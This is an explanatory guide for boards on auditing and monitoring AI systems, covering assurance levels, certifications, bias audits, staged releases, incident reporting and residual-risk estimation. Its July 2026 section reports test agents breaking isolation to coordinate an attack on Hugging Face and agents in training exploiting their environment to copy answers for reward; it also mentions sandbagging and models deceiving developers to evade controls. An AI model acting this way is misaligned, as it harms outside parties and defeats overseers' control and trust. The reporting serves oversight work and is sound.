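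Reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, and neither limited nor reasonable assurance corresponds to a fixed probability of being right. If a company withholds evidence, its financial auditors can qualify their opinion or refuse to give one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI auditors should likewise draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

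### Four levels for auditing AI developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The table gives their rough cost estimates and their January 2026 view of when each level would be feasible.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
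| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors send prompts to several versions of one system, read the model's written reasoning and can switch its safety classifiers on and off. They run their own tests, do some red-teaming and interview a few key staff. They largely rely on the company's account of everything else, including how it trained the model. They can find dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures of the safety measures and obvious gaps between policies and documents. They would miss abilities that take great skill to draw out, staff who don't follow the documented process, and anything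 the company has hidden.

AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can remove all the model's safety measures, see some of its internal workings and read samples of training logs, records of decisions and reports of past incidents. They repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they are auditing is the one customers use. They also look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. These checks can expose carelessness, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine. The auditors could still miss problems elsewhere, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud, because they assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

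At AAL-3, auditors can examine any system, process or decision, with full access to the models. They follow major decisions as they happen, monitor the systems continuously and account for the company's computing power, which should reveal any large undisclosed training run. Someone other than the company must fund the audit. These auditors should detect most concealment, but not a conspiracy among several parties or tampering with the monitoring equipment.

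AAL-4 uses methods from arms control. Several separate teams of auditors make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could detect deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs, but not a completely new method of evasion. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need audits like this to verify an agreement on AI safety.

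For now, they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that promote or carry out AI assessments, so they have an interest in more auditing. They also acknowledge how little the lower levels can show, and note that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. Directors who are used to financial audits should therefore not assume that "moderate" assurance is close to "reasonable" assurance.

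An AAL-1 audit, like a model-level internal audit, would probably have missed the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, which is when someone draws a wrong conclusion about a whole from one part of it.

Abstraction errors can also arise when somebody changes a system's settings after the audit, or when parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. For example, a chatbot that cannot cancel bookings might pass a cancellation request to another agent that can. A company might also protect its public service well but store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) where thieves could copy them and run the model without filters.

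### Whether any audit has reached AAL-2

No published audit appears to have claimed AAL-2 by early December 2026. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's work inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 probably comes closest to AAL-2, because its team had access similar to an employee's. But that work concentrated on automated research, while an AAL-2 audit also covers the company's broader practices. AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors, and in January Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that someone set up an accreditation programme.

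Demand for such audits may soon grow. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They have not set a date for the auditors to finish.

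The accord does not specify who may do the assessments or define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from strict entry requirements, but the criticism is sound, because a company could meet the deadline by hiring somebody to test one model for three weeks. If the contract named an assurance level, the board would at least know what the auditor could not have found.

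### Certificates, assessments and evaluations

Directors may hear that a system is "certified" or "independently assessed" without learning what anybody checked. Four common products are easy to confuse:

| Product | Subject | Who does the work | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The way a company manages AI | An outside certifier | Usually three years, with yearly checks |
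| EU conformity assessment | One high-risk AI system | Often the supplier itself | Until somebody substantially changes the system |
| New York City bias audit | One hiring tool's results by sex, race and ethnicity | An independent auditor | One year |
| Technical evaluation | One version of a model on particular tests | The developer or outside testers | Until the model or its settings change |

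To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, the certifier checks that it meets the standard in practice as well as on paper. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets requirements for certifiers, including their auditors' skills. The certificate does not establish that a particular product works well enough or that its residual risk is acceptable. It may also cover only one division, so a board should read the statement of scope.

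Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Desai's firm, Schellman. The classifier gap opened four months later. Certifiers sample a company's management routines and do not check that every filter is running on every route, so the gap doesn't mean that Schellman made a mistake. For the same reason, a director would have been wrong to treat the certificate as evidence that the filters were on.

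Under the EU's AI Act, a supplier must complete a conformity assessment before it puts a high-risk system on the market. The airline's recruitment tool would count as high-risk if the supplier sold it in Europe. The supplier could do the assessment itself, as the Act allows for most high-risk systems that are not part of another regulated product. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already need outside approval. Even a thorough assessment of the tool would not reveal that the airline's recruiters had stopped reading most applications.

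The Act also requires these suppliers to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting their products. European standards bodies have written a standard for this, EN 18286, which CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes as suitable for any sector. The standard covers the supplier's procedures, so meeting it does not prove that a particular system is accurate.

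An amendment to the EU AI Act has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. If a supplier says today that its hiring tool complies with the Act, the airline should ask which duties it means and who checked.

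A bias audit is much narrower. Suppose 6,000 men and 6,000 women apply to the airline, and the tool puts 300 men and 200 women in the top 500. The selection rates are 5% and 3.3%, so the impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) is 0.67. New York's law makes employers publish such ratios but sets no minimum, so the airline could publish 0.67 and keep using the tool. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, or whether the applicants at the top make good cabin crew.

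A technical evaluation can be rigorous about one model and still reveal nothing about the company. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. One of the testers was AVERI, a nonprofit that Brundage founded to promote AI auditing. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts nobody had used before. The encrypted prompts and the model's weights went into a secure part of Google's computers that ran only code both sides had approved. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results.

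This solves a problem, because a developer that sees the questions can train its next model to answer them. It is also technical progress, since Brundage and colleagues had reported in January that a similar method had worked only on small systems not in commercial use. But the test did not cover Google's other models, its security or its decisions about releases.

Some products combine these approaches, such as one Desai describes from the AICPA, an American accountants' body, and AIUC, an AI insurance company. It pairs SOC 2, an accountant's report on a company's controls over areas such as data security, with a certificate for AI agents that requires new technical tests every quarter. This fixes some of the gaps, but the buyer still has to check which agents and controls it covers.

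### What happened when New York required audits

New York City began enforcing its law on hiring algorithms, Local Law 144, in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students looked for these documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

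The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. If the airline's recruiters can overrule the ranking, the airline might conclude that it doesn't need an audit, and it doesn't have to tell anyone about that decision. An outsider who finds no audit report cannot tell whether the employer uses no automated tool, uses an exempt one or is ignoring the law.

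The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and staff misdirected three-quarters of them.

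The department relied mainly on complaints, which was unlikely to work well because applicants often don't know that software ranked them. The two investigations show that requiring an audit achieves little if employers can exempt themselves and nobody checks, though neither measured whether the law made hiring fairer.

### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from industrial pollution audits. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different system in a randomised trial at 473 factories, published in 2013.

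In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Factories in the comparison group continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the tiny particles in smoke and dust. The true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut the most.

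The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show exactly how much each one contributed. Smoke is also much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. If two technicians get very different readings from the same chimney on the same day, at least one has probably made a mistake or lied, whereas two competent AI auditors could disagree because they tested different risks. But AI auditors face much the same commercial pressure, since one who delivers bad news may not get the next contract.

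Financial auditing has long had the same problem. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and earned about $52 million from it in 2000, more than half of that for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal.

To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contract terms, so that developers cannot shop around for the most lenient auditor. These measures would help, but under most of them the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, an arrangement the Gujarat trial changed. The closest equivalent to that trial would be for the six companies in the White House accord to pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign the auditors. With so few qualified auditors, the assignments couldn't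 be completely random, and the body would have to exclude anyone who had recently worked for the company being audited.

A company can also influence an honest auditor by controlling publication. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's reviews, for example, although METR still published serious criticism. The board can reduce this influence by appointing the auditor itself and receiving the full report before managers can ask for changes.

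### Early tests of an assurance framework

Much less evidence exists on whether outside assurance improves AI systems. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues note in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) that AI audits rarely lead to accountability, partly because auditors focus on a model's outputs and neglect the organisation around it. They designed a process that covers both. Assessors work out who is responsible for what at each stage, interview everyone from managers to the people the system affects, and compare the system with a list of good practices. They then write a report with recommendations.

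The researchers tried the assessment process on a tool that labels business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. The process worked in both organisations and uncovered problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need to adapt the process to the organisation and that the timing of an assessment matters.

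This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers tested their own framework on only two cases and did not compare it with another method. They describe their findings as initial and call for larger, longer studies. A useful next step would be to plant known faults in several systems and count how many each team of assessors finds.

### The UK's plans for a profession

The UK government's 2025 roadmap considered certifying individual professionals, certifying methods of assurance and accrediting the firms that provide it. It favoured starting with professionals, because the methods and standards were still immature. The government also planned an £11 million fund for new assurance techniques.

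This order makes sense because a certified method could become outdated within months, while a person with good training can learn the next one. But companies might wrongly treat a qualification as proof of independence. If clients could choose and dismiss their AI auditors, even those with excellent training would face the same pressure as the factories' auditors in Gujarat.

The plans are still at an early stage. The consortium due to draft a code of ethics is in its first year, and the Starmer government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026. A British company that hires an AI auditor today must therefore judge the auditor's competence itself. Desai advises finding out who did the work, how well qualified they were, and which safeguards they tested or left out. The company should also ask whether the auditor helped design any of those safeguards.

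### Mandatory audits and box-ticking

The strongest reason to make audits mandatory is that the people at risk often cannot demand them. A job applicant has no way to inspect the airline's ranking tool, and someone who might die in a biological attack has no contract with the company whose model could help the attacker. A company can also decline a voluntary audit when it expects a bad result. In other industries, governments often acted only after a disaster. Brundage and colleagues mention that the United States began requiring approval of new drugs after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

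Commercial pressure might achieve some of this without a law. The Decoder reports that large customers and insurers could push developers towards audits by requiring them. AVERI, which launched with $7.5 million in funding, wants to encourage a market for these audits. Its founder, Brundage, writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become the main auditor. However, customers and insurers mostly care about losses they might have to pay for, and many of the possible harms would fall on other people.

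According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, three US states have taken first steps toward third-party audits of frontier models. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

The main worry is that companies will buy the cheapest audit that satisfies the law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks and do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, a company that is sued might point to a clean but narrow audit. The Center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that experts still disagree about the key risks and find it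 hard to design tests that measure what they intend. If lawmakers write today's tests into law, auditors may still be running them years after they stop being useful. Desai adds that expensive requirements could shut out smaller developers.

New York's experience supports this worry, and so does Gujarat's old system, where audits were compulsory but most factories that broke the limit passed. But Gujarat's new system shows that compulsory audits can work if the rules give auditors a reason to tell the truth. Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors overseen by a public body that can revoke their accreditation, much as a US regulator oversees the auditors of listed companies. That body would need the staff and money to repeat some audits, which New York's enforcement lacked in practice.

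A sensible law would begin with facts that a second auditor can check. Auditors can already measure how much traffic a developer's filters screen, confirm that the tested model is the one in use and compare release decisions with the company's own policy. An inspector could repeat these checks and penalise an auditor who reported the results wrongly. Nobody can yet verify an opinion that a frontier model is acceptably safe in the same way. Auditors should still give such opinions, with their reasons and the level of assurance, but it would be premature for a law to treat a favourable opinion as proof of safety.

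## Monitoring after release and when to repeat the assessment

Even a careful audit goes out of date as conditions change. The airline approved the refund chatbot until a review on 1 October, but the reasons for that approval could stop being true in March, and staff would find out through monitoring.

### What to record and measure

For every refund question, the airline should log the time, the channel, the question, the answer, the version of the model, the filter's decision and the copy of the refund policy that the chatbot used. If a reviewer saw the answer, the airline should also log the reviewer's decision and how long it took. Without version numbers, staff who discover a run of wrong answers can't easily work out when it began or which customers to repay. For an agent, the log should also include every action and the permission that allowed it. These logs contain personal details,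 so the airline has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

The most direct measure is the error rate in a random sample of live answers, but people have to grade the sample. Changes in the questions are quicker to spot because software can count topics, languages and channels every day. In the airline's early test of 10,000 conversations, bereaved travellers received 40 wrong answers per 1,000 and other customers about 4. If bereaved travellers' share of the questions had risen from 5% to 15%, the overall error rate would have gone from 6 to nearly 10 per 1,000 without any change in the chatbot.

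Staff overrides are harder to interpret. If reviewers normally correct 8% of the answers the filter holds and that rises to 15%, the chatbot has probably got worse. If it falls to 1%, the chatbot may have improved or reviewers may have stopped reading the answers. The airline would need to plant some mistakes to find out which.

Customer complaints arrive late and in small numbers. At 2 wrong answers per 1,000, the chatbot misleads 100 customers a year. If one in ten acts on the answer and half of those complain, the airline gets five complaints a year, and hardly anyone would notice a rise to ten. Staff should still read every complaint, because one can reveal a kind of mistake that nobody tested for.

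A near miss is a failure that a control, or luck, stopped before it did harm. The chatbot drafts 20 wrong answers per 1,000 and the controls stop 18 of them, or about 17 near misses a week. If an update doubled the number of wrong drafts, the airline would see about 35 near misses the following week. But the near-miss count includes only the failures that the controls catch. If the controls started catching 80% of wrong drafts instead of 90%, twice as many errors would reach customers, while near misses would fall only from 17 to 15 a week.

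### How long it takes to notice a doubling

To set an alarm limit, the airline has to decide how large a change it wants to detect and how many false alarms its staff can investigate. Suppose people grade 200 randomly chosen refund answers a week. The airline had planned to raise a warning at 3 errors per 1,000, but that limit is no use with a sample this small, because one error in 200 is already 5 per 1,000.

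At the usual error rate of 2 per 1,000, the graders would find an average of 0.4 mistakes a week. If two mistakes in a week trigger the alarm, chance alone will trigger it in about 6% of weeks, or once every 16 weeks. If the error rate doubles to 4 per 1,000, the airline's limit, the chance of an alarm rises to only 19% a week, so the average wait for one is just over five weeks. By then the chatbot will have answered about 5,000 more refund questions.

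| Answers graded each week | Mistakes that trigger the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a doubling | Refund questions answered in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 1,700 |
| 200 | 2 | 16 weeks | 5 weeks | 5,000 |
| 200 | 3 | 2.5 years | 21 weeks | 20,000 |
| All 960 | 6 | 16 months | 5 weeks | 5,000 |

Waiting for three mistakes instead of two almost eliminates false alarms, but the chatbot answers another 15,000 questions before anyone notices that its error rate has doubled. Those questions would produce about 30 more wrong answers than usual, and about three customers would lose C$650 each. The airline might reasonably accept this, since staff who investigate three false alarms a year may stop taking alarms seriously. Waiting for the third mistake would be a bad choice for a system whose mistakes could injure people. Grading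 every answer avoids most of the trade-off, but at two minutes each it takes 32 hours a week instead of seven.

Rarer errors need much more checking. Graders would have to check 4,000 answers a week to detect a rise from 1 to 2 errors per 10,000 with the same speed and false-alarm rate as the two-mistake rule has here, but the chatbot gets only about 960 refund questions. Crews use the airline's in-flight medical tool 60 times a year, which is too few for sampling to be useful, so a doctor should review every case afterwards.

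### Events that should reopen an approval

Some events should reopen an approval immediately, even if every measure looks normal.

| Event | Example at the airline | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the model behind the chatbot | Repeat the accuracy, red-team and control tests |
| New use | Staff start using the chatbot for baggage claims | Write a new inventory entry, score and assurance case |
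| New permission for an agent | The chatbot may cancel bookings | Score it again, test its security and write a new case |
| Serious incident | The chatbot reveals another customer's booking | Suspend it, find the cause and check similar systems |
| Lapsed assumption | The stored refund policy no longer matches the website | Stop refund answers, correct the policy and trace misled customers |

The approval should name a person who can suspend the system without waiting for a meeting. It should also have an expiry date, because staff will miss some of the events that require a new assessment.

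Unannounced new versions are easy to miss because a supplier can change a model, its safety filter or its hidden instructions without changing the name that the airline's software uses. One unusual answer is weak evidence of a change, since language models often answer the same question in different words. Even a small update can matter, as the forbidden-shortcut experiment with Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 showed.

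The airline's contract should specify a fixed, dated version and require advance notice of changes. Staff can also use software to ask the chatbot the same 500 questions every night and count the answers that differ in substance from those it gave on the day of approval. If the usual number is 15 and one night it is 60, something has probably changed. The count doesn't show whether the new answers are worse, and doubling the error rate would add only about one mistake in 500 answers. The airline would still have to ask the supplier what happened and repeat the full test.

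### A staged release in Utah

In a staged release, a system gets more freedom as evidence about it builds up. Utah is running a pilot in which AI from the New York company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. The pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from pre-approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it can't treat severe acne.

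In Utah's pilot of AI that issues initial prescriptions, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). But the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that two doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage, and that the sample in the last stage is monthly and covers at least 10% of prescriptions.

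The table applies the 3/n rule to a perfect record at each stage. It assumes one prescription per patient and, in the last stage, 1,000 prescriptions a month.

| Stage | Cases checked | 95% upper bound if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 100 | 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | 500 in total | 0.6% |
| One month of 10% samples | 100 | 3% |
| Nine months of 10% samples | 900 | 0.33% |

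A system with a perfect record over 500 patients could still have a failure rate of 6 per 1,000. After that, doctors check a smaller share of cases just as the number of patients can grow. A fault in one prescription per 1,000 would affect about one patient a month but would appear in the sample only about once every ten months. The last stage can last about nine months at most, because the first two take at least 12 weeks.

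To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and Utah's written approval, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). If doctors disagreed with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as about 10%. Agreement also doesn't prove that a prescription was right, since a doctor who sees the AI's choice first may go along with it.

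The AI must also catch every "hard stop", a rule that makes it hand a patient over to a person, for example because of pregnancy. If only 20 of the 500 patients should have triggered a hard stop, the AI's true miss rate could still be almost 14% even if it caught all 20. Testers can get much better evidence by inventing hundreds of patients who should trigger one. The Utah office says independent auditors stress-test the safeguards. For now, the restriction to low-risk treatments probably protects patients more than the evidence from the first 500 cases does.

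Utah has already tightened the rules for an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. Doctronic could move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own, so good results with blood-pressure tablets can't make up for a lack of evidence about asthma inhalers. Legion Health's renewal pilot has higher targets than Nolla's. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

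Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects to the whole approach, warning that human review becomes episodic instead of continuous. Utah's Medical Board has also raised concerns about supervision. Utah answers that a company advances only if it meets its targets. A company must also report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every prescription. That is a good rule, but it works only if somebody notices the event and connects it with the prescription.

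### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

Sampling works best for failures that somebody expects. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted several days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing, according to the broadcaster KQED.

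Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes near misses in a training run. Agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when the tools they were meant to use didn't work, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for completing the task. Anyone who counted only completed tasks would have recorded this as a success.

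If an event should never happen, one occurrence should trigger the alarm, without waiting for an error rate to pass a limit. A single message between agents that are supposed to be isolated shows that the isolation has failed. The refund chatbot has no permission to make payments, so the airline should suspend it after one attempted payment, however accurate its answers are.

Staff also need to keep enough evidence to find the cause of an incident. METR wants investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models again, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also wants them to be able to search the training data to see how often similar incidents happened during training.

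### Which incidents companies must report

Developers of the most capable models must report some incidents to governments. The deadlines below come from METR's (2026) summary of the laws. The EU deadlines are in the code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
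| EU AI Act and code of practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | 72 hours for a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Large developers must also send California a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

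The July incident exposed a gap in the Californian law. A state official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or injured or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside tests designed to bring out that behaviour. The Institute for Law & AI considered it unclear whether the attack met those conditions.

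OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) still concluded that California needed to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

None of these duties applies to the airline, although privacy law might require it to report a leak of customers' bookings. Its threshold for internal reports should be much lower than the legal ones. Staff should tell the chatbot's owner within a day about any event that contradicts an assumption in the assurance case, even if no customer has lost money.

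## Estimating the risk that remains

Before the airline can compare a risk with its tolerance, an analyst has to combine the test results, audit findings and incident reports into an estimate. The methods range from a coloured grid that a team can fill in within an hour to computer models that take months to build. A more precise method gives a better estimate only if the input figures are good.

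### The likelihood-and-impact matrix

Many organisations start with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. A team places each risk in a cell, and the cell's score or colour determines its priority. The airline might use three bands on each side and multiply the band numbers:

| Band | Chance of happening in a year | Loss if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10% | Under C$10,000 |
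| 2 | 10% to 50% | C$10,000 to C$100,000 |
| 3 | Over 50% | Over C$100,000 |

A risk with an 11% chance of costing C$11,000 falls into band 2 for both likelihood and cost, so it scores 4. A risk with a 9% chance of costing C$2 million falls into band 1 for likelihood and band 3 for cost, so it scores 3 and the matrix ranks it lower. But its average yearly loss is C$180,000, almost 150 times the first risk's C$1,210.

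In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks, partly because very different risks end up in the same cell.

A matrix can even do worse than chance. In one of Cox's examples, likelihood and impact both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides each at 0.5. A risk is high if both values are above 0.5, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. Its true size is its likelihood multiplied by its impact. Suppose the likelihood and impact of every risk add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.6 and an impact of 0.15 is medium, and its true size is 0.09. A risk with values of 0.4 and 0.35 is low, but its true size is 0.14. Every medium risk is smaller than 0.125, and every low risk is at least that large. Anyone who used the matrix to pick the larger of a medium and a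 low risk would always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

This example depends on likelihood falling as impact rises. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, notes that the matrix may do better if the two are unrelated, though it still makes mistakes. For the airline, likelihood does fall as impact rises. Its refund chatbot often makes small mistakes, while its in-flight medical tool might very rarely contribute to a death. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats another of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

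Better bands remove some of these errors. If each band on the likelihood and severity scales covers values ten times as large as the band before it, the team can add the two band numbers instead of multiplying them. A risk whose total is at least two points higher than another's is then always larger, as long as the top and bottom bands are not open-ended. Two risks with the same total can still differ in size by a factor of almost 100.

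Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations but finds them very effective for getting quick results in a workshop and for presenting data. This makes them useful for organising a discussion. Staff from customer service, law and IT can sort 30 risks in an afternoon, and disagreeing about where one belongs may reveal that they are imagining different accidents. However, Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk-management software, argues that people should spend less time debating whether a likelihood is a 3 or a 4 and more time working out how accidents could happen and whether the critical controls are reliable. The airline could use a matrix to choose which risks to estimate properly, but it can't compare a colour on the matrix with a limit of 4 errors per 1,000.

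### Discounting a score for controls

Risk teams often score the inherent risk first and then reduce the score to allow for controls. For example, a team might give a risk 20 out of 25, judge the controls 75% effective and record a residual score of 5. Taking 75% off has no clear meaning, because a score of 20 does not mean a risk four times as large as a score of 5. The discount also tends to reflect how a control should work rather than how it works in practice. A team using this method would have applied a large discount for Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers even during the months when they were off for contractors.

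Anthropic used a more careful, qualitative version of this method in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), which reviewed the report, it named the factors that reduced the risk for each of eight routes to catastrophe and estimated how strong each factor was. Reviewers can then challenge each factor separately, which they couldn't do with a single overall discount.

When staff can count failures, they should apply the discount to the error rate. They also need to know whether the controls miss the same failures.

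### Two controls that miss the same mistakes

A second assistant at the airline answers two million questions a year about baggage, check-in and travel documents. Without controls, it gets 0.5% of them wrong. A filter stops 90% of the wrong answers. People would need about 67,000 hours a year to check everything else at two minutes per answer, so a second AI model reviews those answers instead. In a separate test on a random sample of wrong answers, the reviewing model stopped 80%. The airline will tolerate 300 wrong answers a year reaching customers.

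| | Reviewer's misses are unrelated to the filter's | Reviewer tends to miss what the filter missed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before controls | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Left after the filter | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped by the reviewer | 800 (80%) | 400 (40%) |
| Reach customers | 200 | 600 |
| Compared with the limit of 300 | Within it | Twice the limit |

The reviewer can stop 80% of wrong answers in its own test but only 40% in live use, even if it catches each type of mistake at the same rate. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 wrong answers are obvious, such as a baggage allowance of 230 kg, and 1,000 are subtle, such as a rule that applies only to a partner airline's flights. The filter stops 8,900 of the obvious mistakes and 100 of the subtle ones, or 90% overall. The reviewer can stop 85% of obvious mistakes and 35% of subtle ones, which would be 80% of a random sample of all the wrong answers.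 But the filter leaves 100 obvious mistakes and 900 subtle ones, of which the reviewer stops 85 and 315. That is 400 of the remaining 1,000, or 40%.

The two separate test results don't show how far the misses overlap, so anywhere from 0 to 1,000 wrong answers could reach customers. If the analyst considered the two columns equally likely, the expected number would be 400, which is still over the limit.

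To stay within the limit, the reviewer has to stop at least 70% of the wrong answers that get past the filter. Staff should collect 100 of those answers and test the reviewer on them. If it stops 40, its true rate is probably between 30% and 50%, so the airline can be confident the reviewer isn't good enough. Improving the reviewer on obvious mistakes would hardly help, because few of them reach it. The airline would need a different kind of control, such as having people check all answers about passports and visas.

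### Simulating a year's losses

The cost of wrong answers depends on their consequences as well as their number. Most customers who are told the wrong baggage limit lose nothing, some pay a fee at the airport, and a few miss a flight. A Monte Carlo simulation combines uncertainty about both the number of wrong answers and their consequences by generating thousands of possible years.

Before testing the reviewer, the analyst is 90% sure that between 200 and 600 wrong answers will reach customers next year, and 90% sure that they will cost customers an average of C$20 to C$320 each. The computer draws one value for each quantity, usually near the middle of its range and occasionally outside it, and multiplies them to get one year's loss. It repeats this 10,000 times and sorts the results.

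The first column of results below covers these ordinary mistakes. The second adds a 2% chance each year that the assistant gives out an outdated passport rule for several days, costing customers C$2 million. The figures assume lognormal distributions, in which a value is as likely to be double the median as half of it.

| Customers' yearly loss | Ordinary mistakes | With the rare failure |
|---|---|---|
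| Mean | C$42,000 | C$82,000 |
| Median | C$28,000 | C$28,000 |
| Exceeded in 95% of years | C$6,000 | C$6,000 |
| Exceeded in 5% of years | C$123,000 | C$151,000 |
| Exceeded in 1% of years | C$228,000 | About C$2 million |

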